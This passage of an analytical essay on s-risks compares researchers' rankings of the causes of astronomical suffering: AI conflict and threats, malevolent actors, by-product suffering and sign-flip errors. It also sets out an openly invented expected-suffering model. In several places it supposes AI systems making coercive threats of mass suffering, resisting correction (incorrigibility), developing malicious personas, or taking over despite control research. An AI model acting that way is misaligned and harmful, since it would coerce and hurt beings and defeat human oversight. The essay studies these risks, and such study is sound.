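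On tractability, he argued that it should be easier to prevent only the worst conflicts than to prevent them and also get everything else right about AI. But he acknowledged that working on alignment and cooperation in general might be the best way to prevent conflict, and that if alignment had already failed, stopping the misaligned systems from fighting might be harder than preventing the failure would have been. He still favoured working on conflict directly, because so few people had tried it that researchers would probably learn a lot from trying.

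The argument from neglect was simpler. Very little technical work outside the Center aimed to prevent the kinds of misalignment that lead to great suffering, and Clifton expected this to continue. He also warned that his account of priorities was not thorough, and that some very smart people disagreed with him about how likely catastrophic conflict between AI systems was.

### Malevolence in second place

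The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Plans for 2021 & Review of 2020* gives the clearest order of any of its documents: conflict is the first focus area and malevolence the second. But the staff also planned to assess how important malevolence was relative to their other work, so they put conflict first before they had finished comparing the two. Momentum probably played a part, since the Center reported significant progress on conflict in 2020 in a separate summary of its plans and said that conflict would remain its main priority in 2021.

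*Priority areas*, a page the Center on Long-Term Risk first published in August 2020, listed four areas the center's staff considered among the most important: interactions between AI systems, AI governance, decision theory and malevolent actors. The staff argued for working on malevolent actors partly because such people could make international conflict worse. The list had no separate entry for near misses or suffering as a side effect. The staff noted that they had studied s-risks only since 2013 and expected to change their minds about many important questions.

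Their order therefore reflected an early judgement about a young field. The Center on Long-Term Risk now describes the 2020 list as outdated on its *Research* page, although several of the list's areas still influence the Center's priorities.

### From conflict to malicious AI

For the next few years, the Center on Long-Term Risk's projects remained close to Clifton's agenda. In its 2022 review, the Center no longer listed malevolence as a separate research programme. The three programmes it named were AI conflict, cooperation between distant agents that make decisions in similar ways, and overall strategy for reducing s-risks.

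It remained part of the research on conflict, however. In the 2021 overview, Clifton had listed an intrinsic wish to harm others as one possible cause of conflict, and had asked how an AI could acquire such a wish in a form that would lead to vast suffering. Macé and his colleagues took up a similar question in 2023 in their work on spite, which doesn't fit neatly under conflict or malevolence because it can lead to both war and cruelty.

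Clifton stepped down as executive director in January 2025. His successors, Taylor and Cook (2025), in *2025 Plans*, wanted the Center to become a recognised leader in one area of research by the end of the year. They hoped this would help its researchers work with AI companies and the wider AI safety community. They considered three topics:

- the personas that language models take on
- how models behave when several of them interact for a long time
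- how future AI assistants could help with research on strategy.

Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk planned to choose a topic by how tractable it was, how well it suited the team, and what chances it offered for outside collaboration. They had already limited themselves to research likely to help with s-risks, but none of the three criteria measures the size of a risk. In the same plans, the center still described conflict as a major risk factor that it had long focused on. The researchers then chose to study personas, which had the advantage that anyone with access to a language model could run experiments on them.

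In *A Case for Model Persona Research*, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk in December 2025, Niels Warncke, Maxime Riché and Daniel Tan argued that if an AI is going to be misaligned, it is better for it to be indifferent to people than malicious. Sadistic or spiteful people have caused great suffering when they had power, and a powerful AI with similar traits could produce an outcome much worse than the destruction of everything valuable. The researchers concluded that studying how malicious personas emerge is more relevant to s-risks than other research agendas in AI safety.

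That conclusion is a ranking of research agendas, not of causes of suffering. It leaves out work to keep cruel people out of government, for example, because that isn't AI safety research. Warncke and his colleagues also listed ways in which their research might fail to help. Strong training might push every highly capable AI towards the same behaviour, whatever persona it started with, or a superintelligence might have a character so alien that human ideas about personality don't apply to it. They described the research as a bet that the first powerful systems will resemble today's.

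### The Center's statements in 2026

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Model Persona Research Agenda* (Warncke, 2026) describes a wider concern than Clifton's. The Center's staff worry mainly about the deliberate creation of suffering. Their earlier experiments measured traits that could make s-risks more likely, with a focus on conflict. They now also consider motives for causing suffering outside conflict, so they pay more attention to spite, sadism and the desire to punish.

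Warncke adds that "no specific path to catastrophe stands out as particularly likely". This makes it hard to work backwards from a catastrophe to the research that would prevent it, so he prefers research that would teach something useful in many scenarios. His view doesn't directly contradict the 2021 claim, because an unlikely cause can still have very high expected suffering. But it gives less reason to specialise in a single cause than Clifton's preface, which described conflict as one of the most important.

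The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (July 2026) announced that its persona research would concentrate on malevolent personas. The staff also continued to work on safe Pareto improvements, arrangements that make failed bargaining less destructive, and called them one of the most robust ways to guard against catastrophic conflict between AI systems. On its current *About us* page, the Center lists both harmful tendencies in AI systems and failures of cooperation between them, without saying which matters more.

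Counting projects would give a misleading ranking of the pathways, because the counts also depend on how many people have the right skills. Of the eight research fellows the Center on Long-Term Risk took on for the summer of 2026, six worked on personas (malicious AI), one on safe Pareto improvements (conflict) and one on overall strategy. The Center reported that a severe shortage of people was holding back its work on safe Pareto improvements, and it designed a four-week course to train more. Persona research needs skills that are common in machine learning, while safe Pareto improvements need game theory and a good deal of background reading.

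Funding and staff departures also matter in such a small group. The Center on Long-Term Risk had about ten full-time staff in 2020 and reported a funding shortfall in 2022. Taylor left in August 2025, within a year of taking charge of its research, because she expected to do more good working on other problems. At the end of 2025, the Center was trying to raise $400,000, partly to hire one to three empirical researchers and one conceptual researcher.

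The Center's view of the size of each risk has changed less than its projects have. Since 2021, its staff have been most worried about suffering that someone inflicts on purpose. Among the causes of such suffering, they clearly ranked conflict first at the start of the decade, and now seem to treat malicious motives as a comparable concern. They haven't published a new comparison of the two. When a reader of the 2026 agenda on safe Pareto improvements doubted that the research would have much impact, DiGiovanni replied that he had written it for people who already shared the Center's general priorities.

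### Baumann and the Center for Reducing Suffering

Baumann doesn't rank the classes in his typology, except to say that natural s-risks seem less worrying than incidental and agential ones. He says the distribution of expected future suffering is an open question. He worries that s-risks may be spread over many sources, including some that nobody has imagined, in which case ranking the known examples could give a false picture. He leaves it to future research to determine which s-risks involve the most expected suffering and which are most tractable and neglected. The typology dates from 2018, and he left these questions open when he updated it in 2022.

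His colleague Ajantaival (2025) argues in *Addressing challenges for s-risk reduction* that people who don't know which risk is worst can work on factors that contribute to many of them, such as narrow moral concern, fanaticism, vengefulness among the powerful and incentives to ignore harm. Ajantaival borrows Vinding's image of a landscape where dangerous futures are peaks. We can stay on low ground without knowing where every peak is, provided we can tell which directions lead uphill.

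Suppose a specialised project would halve the suffering from a single cause, and a broad one would reduce the suffering from every cause by a fifth, including unknown ones. The specialised project removes more only if its target accounts for over 40% of all expected suffering. If four known causes and several unknown ones had roughly equal shares, none would come close to 40%. But broad projects may reduce suffering by much less than a fifth, because it's easier to improve one AI system's training than a whole society's values.

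Ajantaival lists five kinds of work that have substantial support among people who study s-risks:

- building a movement of people who want to prevent them
- increasing concern for suffering
- promoting cooperation
- making AI safer in the worst cases
- guarding against malevolent people.

He doesn't rank these, and says there is no clear consensus on which are most promising. He accepts that some people will do the most good by specialising in one area, depending on their skills. His disagreement with the Center on Long-Term Risk is therefore mostly about how much anyone knows. If the Center could show that conflict or malicious AI accounts for most expected suffering, Ajantaival's argument for a broad focus would be much weaker. Warncke's statement that no path stands out brings the two groups closer together.

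### Tomasik on near misses

Brian Tomasik thinks it isn't obvious that near misses carry more total risk of suffering than either AI with no interest in human values or AI that shares them fully. An AI with partly human values might avoid the worst agony, but a sign error, or a more realistic failure with a similar effect, could cause so much suffering that near misses would be the most dangerous outcome even if such errors were very unlikely. He says he doesn't know enough to have a firm opinion.

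Tomasik also compares near misses with changes in people's own values. A near-miss AI could be thought of as having human values with some random errors added, and the values of future generations will also change unpredictably. He is somewhat less worried about future generations, because human brains are similar and basic instincts make it hard to imagine most people wanting as much suffering as possible. An AI lacks these instincts and might fully understand what its makers meant without caring.

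His main worry about human values is retribution. Many religious believers have thought it just for most of humanity to suffer eternal torture, and such beliefs could become more popular among powerful people. He expects them to keep declining as education spreads, at least for the next few decades. He therefore tentatively ranks the worst AI errors above the cruelty that ordinary changes in human values might produce. This comparison doesn't cover a single sadistic ruler, who could have values that most people would reject.

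### Althaus on malevolence and DiGiovanni on cooperation

Althaus and Baumann argued in 2020 that malevolent leaders deserved more attention, partly because few people worked on the problem. They did not claim that such leaders were a larger source of expected suffering than AI conflict.

Althaus came closer to a ranking in his later work on fanaticism. Judging mainly by the history of mass violence, he and his co-authors think people misusing obedient AI may cause the worst futures and that technology will gradually remove accidental harm. These views tentatively imply that human cruelty ranks above both misaligned AI and side effects.

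DiGiovanni's 2023 beginner's guide compares kinds of work more directly than it compares causes. His preference for cooperation research over alignment research is a reason to work on conflict, but it doesn't show that conflict is the largest cause. Someone could agree with him while believing that side effects will produce more suffering but that nobody has found a reliable way to prevent them.

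If past suffering were the only guide, his view of factory farming would make side effects a strong candidate for first place.

### Support for incidental suffering

No researcher in this literature seems to have explicitly ranked incidental suffering first. Those who emphasise it, such as Leighton and Veldran or Stewart, usually argue that people neglect it, which doesn't show that it would exceed the suffering from threats or cruelty.

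The gap may exist partly because researchers who study the welfare of animals and digital minds often treat it as a moral problem in its own right. They can argue that companies should avoid creating software that suffers without deciding whether a war between superintelligences would be worse. Researchers who compare s-risks tend to come from groups that already specialise in conflict or malevolence.

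Those groups are also closely connected. Althaus co-wrote the definition of s-risks that the Center on Long-Term Risk adopted, and he and Baumann wrote together about malevolence. Baumann developed the idea of surrogate goals with Caspar Oesterheld at the Center on Long-Term Risk, before the Center for Reducing Suffering published his typology. Agreement among members of these groups that deliberate suffering is a leading concern is therefore weaker evidence than the same agreement among independent researchers would be.

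### Assessments from outside the field

80,000 Hours lists s-risks as a problem it sometimes recommends working on, below its top priorities. It concentrates on extinction partly because it guesses that outcomes worse than extinction are much less likely. How likely s-risks are depends heavily on how they are defined. 80,000 Hours also thinks some future suffering is very likely, potentially far more than Earth has seen so far, because there may be many more beings living a great variety of lives.

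It offers a general reason for optimism in agents' tendency to seek happiness and avoid suffering. But it also notes that space settlement could greatly increase the scale of whatever happens, and that people have already tolerated slavery and factory farming. In both cases, the suffering was mainly a side effect, yet much of the s-risk work on AI that it describes deals with interactions between AI systems or design mistakes. It doesn't identify the largest cause.

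Two reviewers assessed Clifton's agenda in a newsletter about AI alignment research. One was broadly sympathetic and found it plausible that extortion could play an important role in the worst outcomes, but worried more about distributional shift combined with incorrigibility. In distributional shift, an AI meets situations unlike those in its training and may behave badly. An incorrigible AI resists people's attempts to correct it. Both can happen with a single AI and no rival, so this concern is closer to alignment failure than to conflict.

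The other reviewer thought conflict and threats were the most plausible route to an s-risk. This reviewer saw little reason to expect an immoral AI, and thought an amoral one would have little reason to want humans to suffer rather than not exist. The reviewer therefore thought Clifton's agenda made sense for people who think s-risks matter far more than extinction. It made less sense for others, because the reviewer considered an AI that doesn't care about people both more likely and easier to address with technical research.

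This argument for putting conflict first is clearer than most of the Center's own statements, and it comes from someone outside the group. But it covers only human suffering, and an amoral AI might still create workers or simulations that suffer. The review also appeared before experiments showed that faulty training can make language models malicious, so its author might now give more weight to immoral AI.

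Another reader objected that parts of the agenda would also help with an AI that doesn't care about people, because many plans for safe AI have humans supervise it, and the supervisors would need to know when to believe its commitments. The reviewer agreed that the work had some use there but thought other approaches targeted the problem more directly.

### Numerical estimates

No named researcher appears to have published a probability for any of the four causes, and no published survey seems to have had s-risk researchers compare them. Max Daniel and 80,000 Hours disagreed about how s-risks compare with extinction, but neither put numbers on the comparison. Buhler gave no figure for sadism either.

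The existing numbers don't compare the causes. Caviola and Saad asked about the chance of digital minds, which several causes may depend on, and Tomasik gave one in a million only as an illustration.

A survey of researchers would be easy to run and would show how much they disagree, which nobody has measured. It would be poor evidence about the true probabilities, though, because so few people work explicitly on s-risks that most respondents would know one another's arguments, and many would have worked for the same two organisations.

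The table lists the main positions. Those marked "undated" come from pages that give no date.

| Who | Date | Position | Stated ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clifton | 2019–20 | Conflict is among the most important s-risks, and threats may be among the largest | The Cold War, and the greater harm that AI could do |
| Center on Long-Term Risk | March 2021 | Several agential s-risks are among the largest in expectation | Conflict is among the most plausible routes to astronomical suffering |
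| Center on Long-Term Risk | Plans for 2021 | Conflict first, malevolence second | None for the order, which the staff still planned to examine |
| Center on Long-Term Risk | 2026 | Deliberate suffering is the main concern, but no path is particularly likely | Malicious AI could be worse than indifferent AI, and the future is very uncertain |
| Althaus and Baumann | 2020 | Malevolent leaders deserve more attention | Past tyrants, the power AI would give them, and neglect |
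| Baumann | 2018, updated 2022 | No ranking, except that natural s-risks seem less worrying | Suffering may come from many sources, some unknown |
| Ajantaival | 2025 | Work on shared risk factors when unsure which risk is worst | Broad measures help against many risks at once |
| Tomasik | Undated | Unsure whether near misses are worse than other outcomes | A sign error could be devastating, but partly human values might prevent the worst agony |
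| DiGiovanni | 2023 | Cooperation research is arguably more robust than alignment work | Alignment can increase some s-risks |
| Leighton and Veldran | 2026 | AI that follows flawed human values is especially overlooked | Governments and developers neglect large-scale suffering |
| 80,000 Hours | Undated | Outcomes worse than extinction are much less likely than extinction | A guess, made uncertain by the lack of research |
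| Sympathetic newsletter reviewer | Undated | Extortion could matter, but distributional shift with incorrigibility is more worrying | None given |
| Other newsletter reviewer | Undated | Conflict and threats are the most plausible route to an s-risk | Amoral AI has little reason to want humans to suffer |

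## Do the grounds for ranking conflict first hold up?

The main argument for putting conflict first rests on two claims. First, an agent that aims to cause suffering can produce far more of it from the same resources than one that causes it as a by-product, because it can design everything for that purpose. Second, conflict may give agents this aim even if they don't want suffering for its own sake. DiGiovanni points out that AI systems that fail to reach a compromise may, as a tactic, create things their rivals disvalue, though none of them wishes to cause harm.

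Cruelty and sign errors could also produce intense suffering, but they require something unusual, either a ruler who wants others to suffer or a mistake that reverses an AI's goals. Conflict requires only that agents with ordinary goals fail to reach a bargain. DiGiovanni accepts that most intelligent agents have reasons to shape the future towards goals other than suffering, which makes s-risks in general less likely. This is less reassuring when agents can make threats, because an agent can pursue almost any goal by threatening to cause suffering.

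### A model of expected suffering

We can write the expected suffering from a cause as the product of three numbers:

expected suffering = probability × share of resources × intensity

The probability is the chance that the cause leads to an s-risk. The share is the fraction of all reachable resources that then goes into producing suffering. The intensity is the suffering per unit of those resources, on a scale where the worst possible is 1. No researcher has proposed this model, and the inputs below are invented for illustration.

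| Cause | Probability | Share of resources | Intensity | Expected suffering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Malevolence | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.5 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Side effects | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 10⁻⁶ |
| Sign flip | 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 1 | 10⁻⁶ |

Conflict ranks first, with 88% of the total. Side effects are ten times as likely to lead to an s-risk and use the same share of resources, but their victims suffer 1/500 as much per unit of resources, so conflict's total is 50 times larger. Malevolence has the same probability and intensity as conflict, and ranks second only because a cruel ruler is assigned a tenth of the resources assigned to coercers in the table.

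Changing a single guess by a factor of 100 can change the ranking. If side effects had an intensity of 0.1, their expected suffering would be 10⁻⁴, twice that of conflict. If a sign flip had a probability of 10⁻⁴, its expected suffering would also be 10⁻⁴. And if coercers used a ten-thousandth of all resources for punishments instead of a hundredth, conflict would fall to 5 × 10⁻⁷ and rank last. Nobody has evidence that would rule out any of these changes.

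The table also leaves out a more ordinary near miss, in which an AI fills space with minds that it wrongly believes to be happy. Suppose such an AI had a 1% chance of taking control, used nearly everything for those minds, and gave them an illness with an intensity of 0.01. The product is again 10⁻⁴. So the argument from intensity gives a reason to rank conflict above side effects only to someone who already believes that by-product suffering is mild and that punishments would be large.

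### How often agents would carry out threats

A threat that works causes no suffering beyond the target's loss, so the probability in the table must be the chance that someone carries out a vast punishment. Suppose there is a 50% chance that several powerful agents share the future, a 20% chance that one of them then threatens mass suffering, and a 10% chance that it carries out the threat. Multiplied, these give the table's 1%. If capable agents carried out only one such threat in a thousand, the probability would be 10⁻⁴, and the figure for conflict would again fall to 5 × 10⁻⁷.

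*Is most expected suffering due to worst-case outcomes?* (2021) describes large-scale threats as very unlikely to materialise. It adds that a plausible mechanism is weak evidence that they will, because people can also construct plausible stories about a third world war.

Clifton's 2021 overview for the Center on Long-Term Risk gives several reasons to expect more failures than this. Because rivals hide information, even two very intelligent agents could reach quite different views of how credible a threat is. They could also misread events. Clifton mentions Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged that a warning of American missiles was false. An agent that had committed itself to automatic retaliation would have had no one to catch the error.

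The overview also describes experiments by Stastny and colleagues on AI systems that learn by playing games with each other. One game was Bach or Stravinsky, in which two players want to attend the same concert but disagree about which. Several learning methods often failed to produce cooperation in this game when the researchers trained the two players separately, as rival companies might. Each player had learned a reasonable way to agree, but the two ways didn't match. The same methods did well in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a simpler game with one obvious cooperative outcome.

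These results make bargaining failure between capable agents more plausible. They provide much less evidence about the 1% in the table, because players who fail to agree on a concert lose a few points and could not make threats in the game. No experiment supports the step from failed bargaining to deliberate mass suffering.

### How bad by-product suffering would be

Indifference can cause suffering without a clash between agents or a failed negotiation, so it seems reasonable to give side effects a higher probability. Whether that probability should be 10% depends on open questions about digital minds, above all whether painless designs would need more resources.

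The intensity matters just as much. A figure of 0.001 suits digital workers, since most of a worker's computing power would go into its job. It suits simulated evolution less well, because a faithful simulation would have to include hunger and predation. If a tenth of the resources in such a simulation went into minds close to the worst possible agony, the average intensity would be about 0.1, which is enough to rank side effects first. That is probably too high even for simulated animals, whose brains also have to see, move and remember. But many values between 0.001 and 0.1 cannot be ruled out.

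### Whether a few worst cases dominate

Conflict's place in the table also reflects the idea that most expected suffering comes from a small number of terrible futures. Gloor argued for this in 2018, and DiGiovanni treats it as a premise of work on s-risks. Suppose that a tenth of possible futures resemble the present and contain one unit of suffering each, while another tenth contain a million units each. Turning all the futures in the first group into paradises would reduce expected suffering by 0.1 units. Lowering the chance of a terrible future from 10% to 9% would reduce it by 10,000 units.

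DiGiovanni gives a second reason to concentrate on the terrible futures. Later generations may remove familiar causes of suffering, such as disease and poverty, without our help, since health and life satisfaction have improved and people have extended moral concern to more beings. But he notes that the argument also depends on a fairly small set of factors accounting for much of the suffering. If mental illness has no single root cause, reducing it may require treating many illnesses separately, and the same could be true of future suffering.

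*Is most expected suffering due to worst-case outcomes?* tests the idea more formally. One criterion is that the worst 1% of outcomes contain more than half of all expected suffering. Another uses the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when every outcome contains the same amount and close to 1 when a few contain nearly everything. The essay suggests a threshold of 0.75, somewhat above the 0.61 to 0.68 that economists estimate for global income.

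The amount of suffering may depend on many independent factors that multiply together, such as how far agents cooperate and what they value. According to the essay, such a product would roughly follow a lognormal distribution, meaning its logarithm follows a bell curve. How unevenly suffering is spread across outcomes then depends only on σ, the standard deviation of that logarithm. The Gini coefficient is erf(σ/2), where erf is the error function. The share of suffering in the worst 1% of outcomes is Φ(σ − 2.33), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

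| σ | Gini coefficient | Share of suffering in the worst 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 9% |
| 2 | 0.84 | 37% |
| 3 | 0.97 | 75% |

At σ = 2, the worst cases dominate by the Gini test but not by the other, so part of the disagreement is about how to define dominance.

The essay looks at other disasters to estimate how unequal the outcomes are. Deaths in war are heavily concentrated in the largest wars, which supports a focus on the worst cases. But police forces spend much, but far from all, of their resources on the most serious crimes, and people who prepare for earthquakes mostly ignore the possibility of one that might kill half the population. The essay also doubts that factory farming clearly dominates the suffering that humans cause today, given industrial fishing and insect farming. It concludes that a significant part of the available effort should go to worst cases and the rest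 to other outcomes.

The same essay questions whether expected suffering varies by more than about six orders of magnitude across states of the world. Even within that range, the worst cases could dominate. If six orders of magnitude covered the middle 95% of outcomes, σ would be about 3.5, and the worst 1% would contain nearly 90% of the suffering. The historical comparisons seem a better reason for caution than the limited range.

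Even if worst cases dominate, conflict isn't necessarily the one to worry about. Multiplying share by intensity in the first table gives how bad each cause would be if it happened. The result is 0.005 for conflict and 1 for a sign flip, so the sign flip would be 200 times worse. Gloor's argument is a reason to look for causes that are both extreme and reasonably likely. Whether conflict is one of them depends on the earlier guesses about threats.

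### Intensity and the number of victims

The model treats one being in agony at intensity 1 as equal to a thousand beings at intensity 0.001, if each takes the same resources. Many people would reject that equivalence, and the ranking depends on it.

If only the number of miserable beings matters, intensity drops out, and side effects would score 10⁻³, ten times as much as conflict. If torture is worse than its intensity alone suggests, we might square the intensity instead. Conflict would then fall by half, to 2.5 × 10⁻⁵, and side effects would fall to 10⁻⁹, far below a sign flip. On a view that gives lexical priority to extreme suffering, only the worst-off victims of side effects would count.

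So the argument from intensity is stronger for people with certain kinds of suffering-focused ethics, which may help explain why groups with such views have concentrated on deliberate harm. It would be less persuasive to an animal advocate who thinks factory farming is so terrible because of the number of victims.

On some moral views, adding up suffering is the wrong way to compare risks. Knutsson draws on the ethics of risk, where it matters who imposes a risk on whom, whether the victims consent, and who benefits. He contrasts a driver who speeds to get an injured person to hospital with one who speeds to make someone's pleasure more intense. Both endanger pedestrians slightly, but only the first seems justified, because the second offers what Knutsson calls a pure benefit, one that doesn't reduce anything bad. He also holds that greater benefits to others don't by themselves justify imposing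 a risk of extreme suffering on someone who hasn't consented.

This view counts most strongly against projects to fill space with happy minds. Knutsson lists the happiness of a newly created being as a possible pure benefit, and the beings who might turn out miserable couldn't consent beforehand. He would therefore have grounds to object to such a project even if its expected suffering were far below that of conflict. The same objection would apply to an agent that used suffering workers for pure enjoyment. Coercion also fails Knutsson's tests, since the coercer gains and those punished do not. His approach doesn't rank the risks, but it implies that a risk's size is only one of several things that matter.

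### Tractability

In the table, conflict causes 50 times as much expected suffering as a sign flip. Halving the chance of a sign flip would reduce expected suffering by 5 × 10⁻⁷. So would halving the suffering from side effects, reducing the risk from malevolence by a tenth, or reducing the risk from conflict by 1%. To choose between these, we would need to know which takes the least work.

The chance of a sign flip looks like the easiest to halve, because developers can quickly test the sign of a training signal. But they have their own reasons to run such tests, so an outsider who urged them to might change the chance of a flip by only a few per cent. In that case, work on conflict could easily achieve more. DiGiovanni makes this point about s-risk work in general, saying that a problem deserves priority only if it's hard or obscure enough that others might not solve it anyway.

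Nobody could tell whether a project had reduced the risk from conflict by 1%, which would mean lowering the table's probability from 1% to 0.99%. A good theory of bargaining might reduce the risk by far more, or not at all because AI systems would have worked out the theory themselves.

In the Center on Long-Term Risk's 2021 overview, Clifton considered the objection that research on conflict might be able to wait, because people with aligned and highly capable AI assistants would be much better placed than we are to design cooperative systems. He replied that alignment may fail early, so that nobody ever has such assistants. Even if it succeeded, the first aligned systems would soon have to bargain over the design of their successors, and fast competition might leave little time to think. These are good reasons to do some work now, though they support preparing for the first dangerous negotiations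 more than solving bargaining in general.

DiGiovanni suggests that malevolent people may be easier to deal with than AI, because we can predict other people much better than we can predict a system nobody has built. In the table, malevolence has a tenth of conflict's expected suffering, so it would deserve the same effort if a year's work on it removed ten times as large a share of the risk as a year's work on conflict. Safeguards against tyrants also have a long history, whereas surrogate goals have only had a few tests on language models.

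*Is most expected suffering due to worst-case outcomes?* raises the more general doubt that some scenarios may contain so much suffering precisely because it is hard to prevent. If that were common, the largest risks would tend to be the least tractable, and ranking causes by size would direct people towards the work that achieves least.

### Neglectedness

Researchers also favour conflict on the ground that few people work on it. If each doubling of effort removes the same share of a risk, one more person removes a share inversely proportional to the number already working on it. If 20 people worked on conflict and two on malevolence, a newcomer would therefore remove ten times as large a share of the risk from malevolence as of the risk from conflict, which would cancel conflict's tenfold lead in the table.

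Those numbers are invented too, and the real ones are hard to work out. DiGiovanni notes that many people who have never heard of s-risks work on problems that affect them, such as political polarisation. Malevolence isn't neglected if we count the professions that exist to restrain people in power, but it is if we count only people who study how a cruel ruler might use advanced AI. The count for side effects varies in a similar way, because the animal welfare movement is large but very few people work on the suffering of software.

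Conflict also looks neglected on the narrow count. Diplomats and soldiers work to prevent wars, but few of them consider what AI systems might threaten to do to digital minds. Clifton noted in 2021 that cooperation between AI systems was attracting more attention, so this advantage may shrink. Neglectedness also only multiplies the other grounds, so a newcomer can achieve nothing on a neglected problem that has no workable solution. A lack of interest may sometimes mean that people have looked for a solution and given up.

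### Availability and unknown risks

A coercer's threat is easy to picture, with a plan, a victim and a demand, and can be analysed with existing game theory. Suffering that arises gradually from thousands of design choices is harder to picture. Baumann warns about this kind of availability bias and deliberately sketches many scenarios briefly instead of describing one in detail. The bias could affect all the inputs to the model, since a scenario may come to seem likelier than it is to someone who has studied it for years. It could affect sign flips even more than conflict, because they are so easy to describe.

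If unknown causes accounted for nine-tenths of expected suffering, conflict's share would fall from 88% to about 9%. Conflict would still be the largest known cause, so someone determined to specialise in a known cause would have no reason to switch, but the case for specialising would be much weaker. *Is most expected suffering due to worst-case outcomes?* credits Vinding with the related point that we can believe the worst outcomes account for most expected suffering and still prefer measures that help in many scenarios, because arguments for focusing on a particular catastrophe usually leave out the ones nobody has thought of.

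### Whether such estimates can guide action

DiGiovanni has since taken this worry much further. Philosophers use "cluelessness" for the problem that we may have no idea whether an action will do more good than harm in the long run. DiGiovanni traces it to *unawareness*. We haven't thought of many of the possible futures, and we can describe the rest only vaguely. For example, "misaligned AI takes over" covers both an AI that fills space with paperclips and one that leaves humans 1% of everything, and these outcomes differ enormously in value.

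*3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (DiGiovanni, 2025) replaces the single expected value of an action with a set of them, one for each reasonable way of filling in the details. One action is better than another only if it has the higher expected value in every case. If its expected value is higher in some cases and lower in others, we can't compare the two actions.

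Applying this rule to the model would leave little of the ranking intact. Suppose the share of resources that coercers spend on punishment ranges from a ten-thousandth to a hundredth, and the probability of a sign flip from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴. The model's figure for conflict then ranges from 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 5 × 10⁻⁵, and its figure for a sign flip from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴. Conflict comes out higher than a sign flip for some combinations of these values but not for others, so under the rule we should suspend judgment.

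DiGiovanni thinks that taking the middle of each range only hides an arbitrary choice, since we have no reason to prefer the middle to another point. We also can't assume that the futures we haven't thought of resemble the ones we have, because the ideas that reach us depend on our interests, whom we talk to and what we happen to read. This seems clearly true of the small, closely connected groups that study s-risks.

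He illustrates the difficulty with research on AI control, which tries to keep AI systems from doing damage even if they have bad goals. He guesses that such work could lower the probability that rogue AI permanently takes over by as much as 2 percentage points, or raise it by as much as 1 because it might make companies complacent. With similar ranges for the other outcomes, the work does good on some estimates and harm on others. He says he made up the numbers, and his point is that nobody can justify narrower ranges.

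The example involves two kinds of doubt. We may not know whether an outcome is worth preventing, as when DiGiovanni questions whether space settlement by humans would be better than settlement by misaligned AI. We may also not know whether our work would prevent the outcome. The first doubt is fairly small for research on conflict, since few people would want a threat to create mass suffering to be carried out. The second is larger, because more believable commitments could lead to more punishments before they lead to fewer.

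DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, argues that to prefer one action for the sake of everyone it affects, we need grounds to think a perfectly informed reasoner would judge its expected consequences better. He argues that we lack those grounds when our understanding is too coarse, as it is when the consequences extend across the cosmos. The conclusion applies to his own research on safe Pareto improvements as much as to any other work on the distant future. He thinks values such as honesty and compassion can still guide us, so he doesn't conclude that nothing matters.

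Critics have attacked each step. Some say that unknown good and bad effects cancel out, so we can ignore them. DiGiovanni answers that not knowing which are larger doesn't show that they are exactly equal. Others say that even weak intuitions do slightly better than chance, which is enough to guide a choice. He replies that we have no direct evidence of this for questions on a cosmic scale, and that other evidence may point the opposite way. Still others object that everyday decisions also involve vague and unforeseen consequences, yet we make them sensibly. He accepts this, but says that in everyday matters we understand the causes or have a record of success, and here we have neither.

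*Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* argues that this conclusion is too strong. The difficulty of a question doesn't show that nobody could reach a reasonable judgment about it through careful investigation. Treating cluelessness as settled would also close off the inquiry that might reduce it.

This objection seems right about comparing causes, where some progress is possible. Engineers may learn whether painless digital workers cost more, and experiments may show how often capable AI systems carry out threats in games at a loss to themselves. Either result could narrow one of the ranges in the model by a factor of ten or more. The objection is less convincing about whether a particular project reduces suffering overall, because we could estimate a risk better and still not know what side effects an attempt to reduce it would have.
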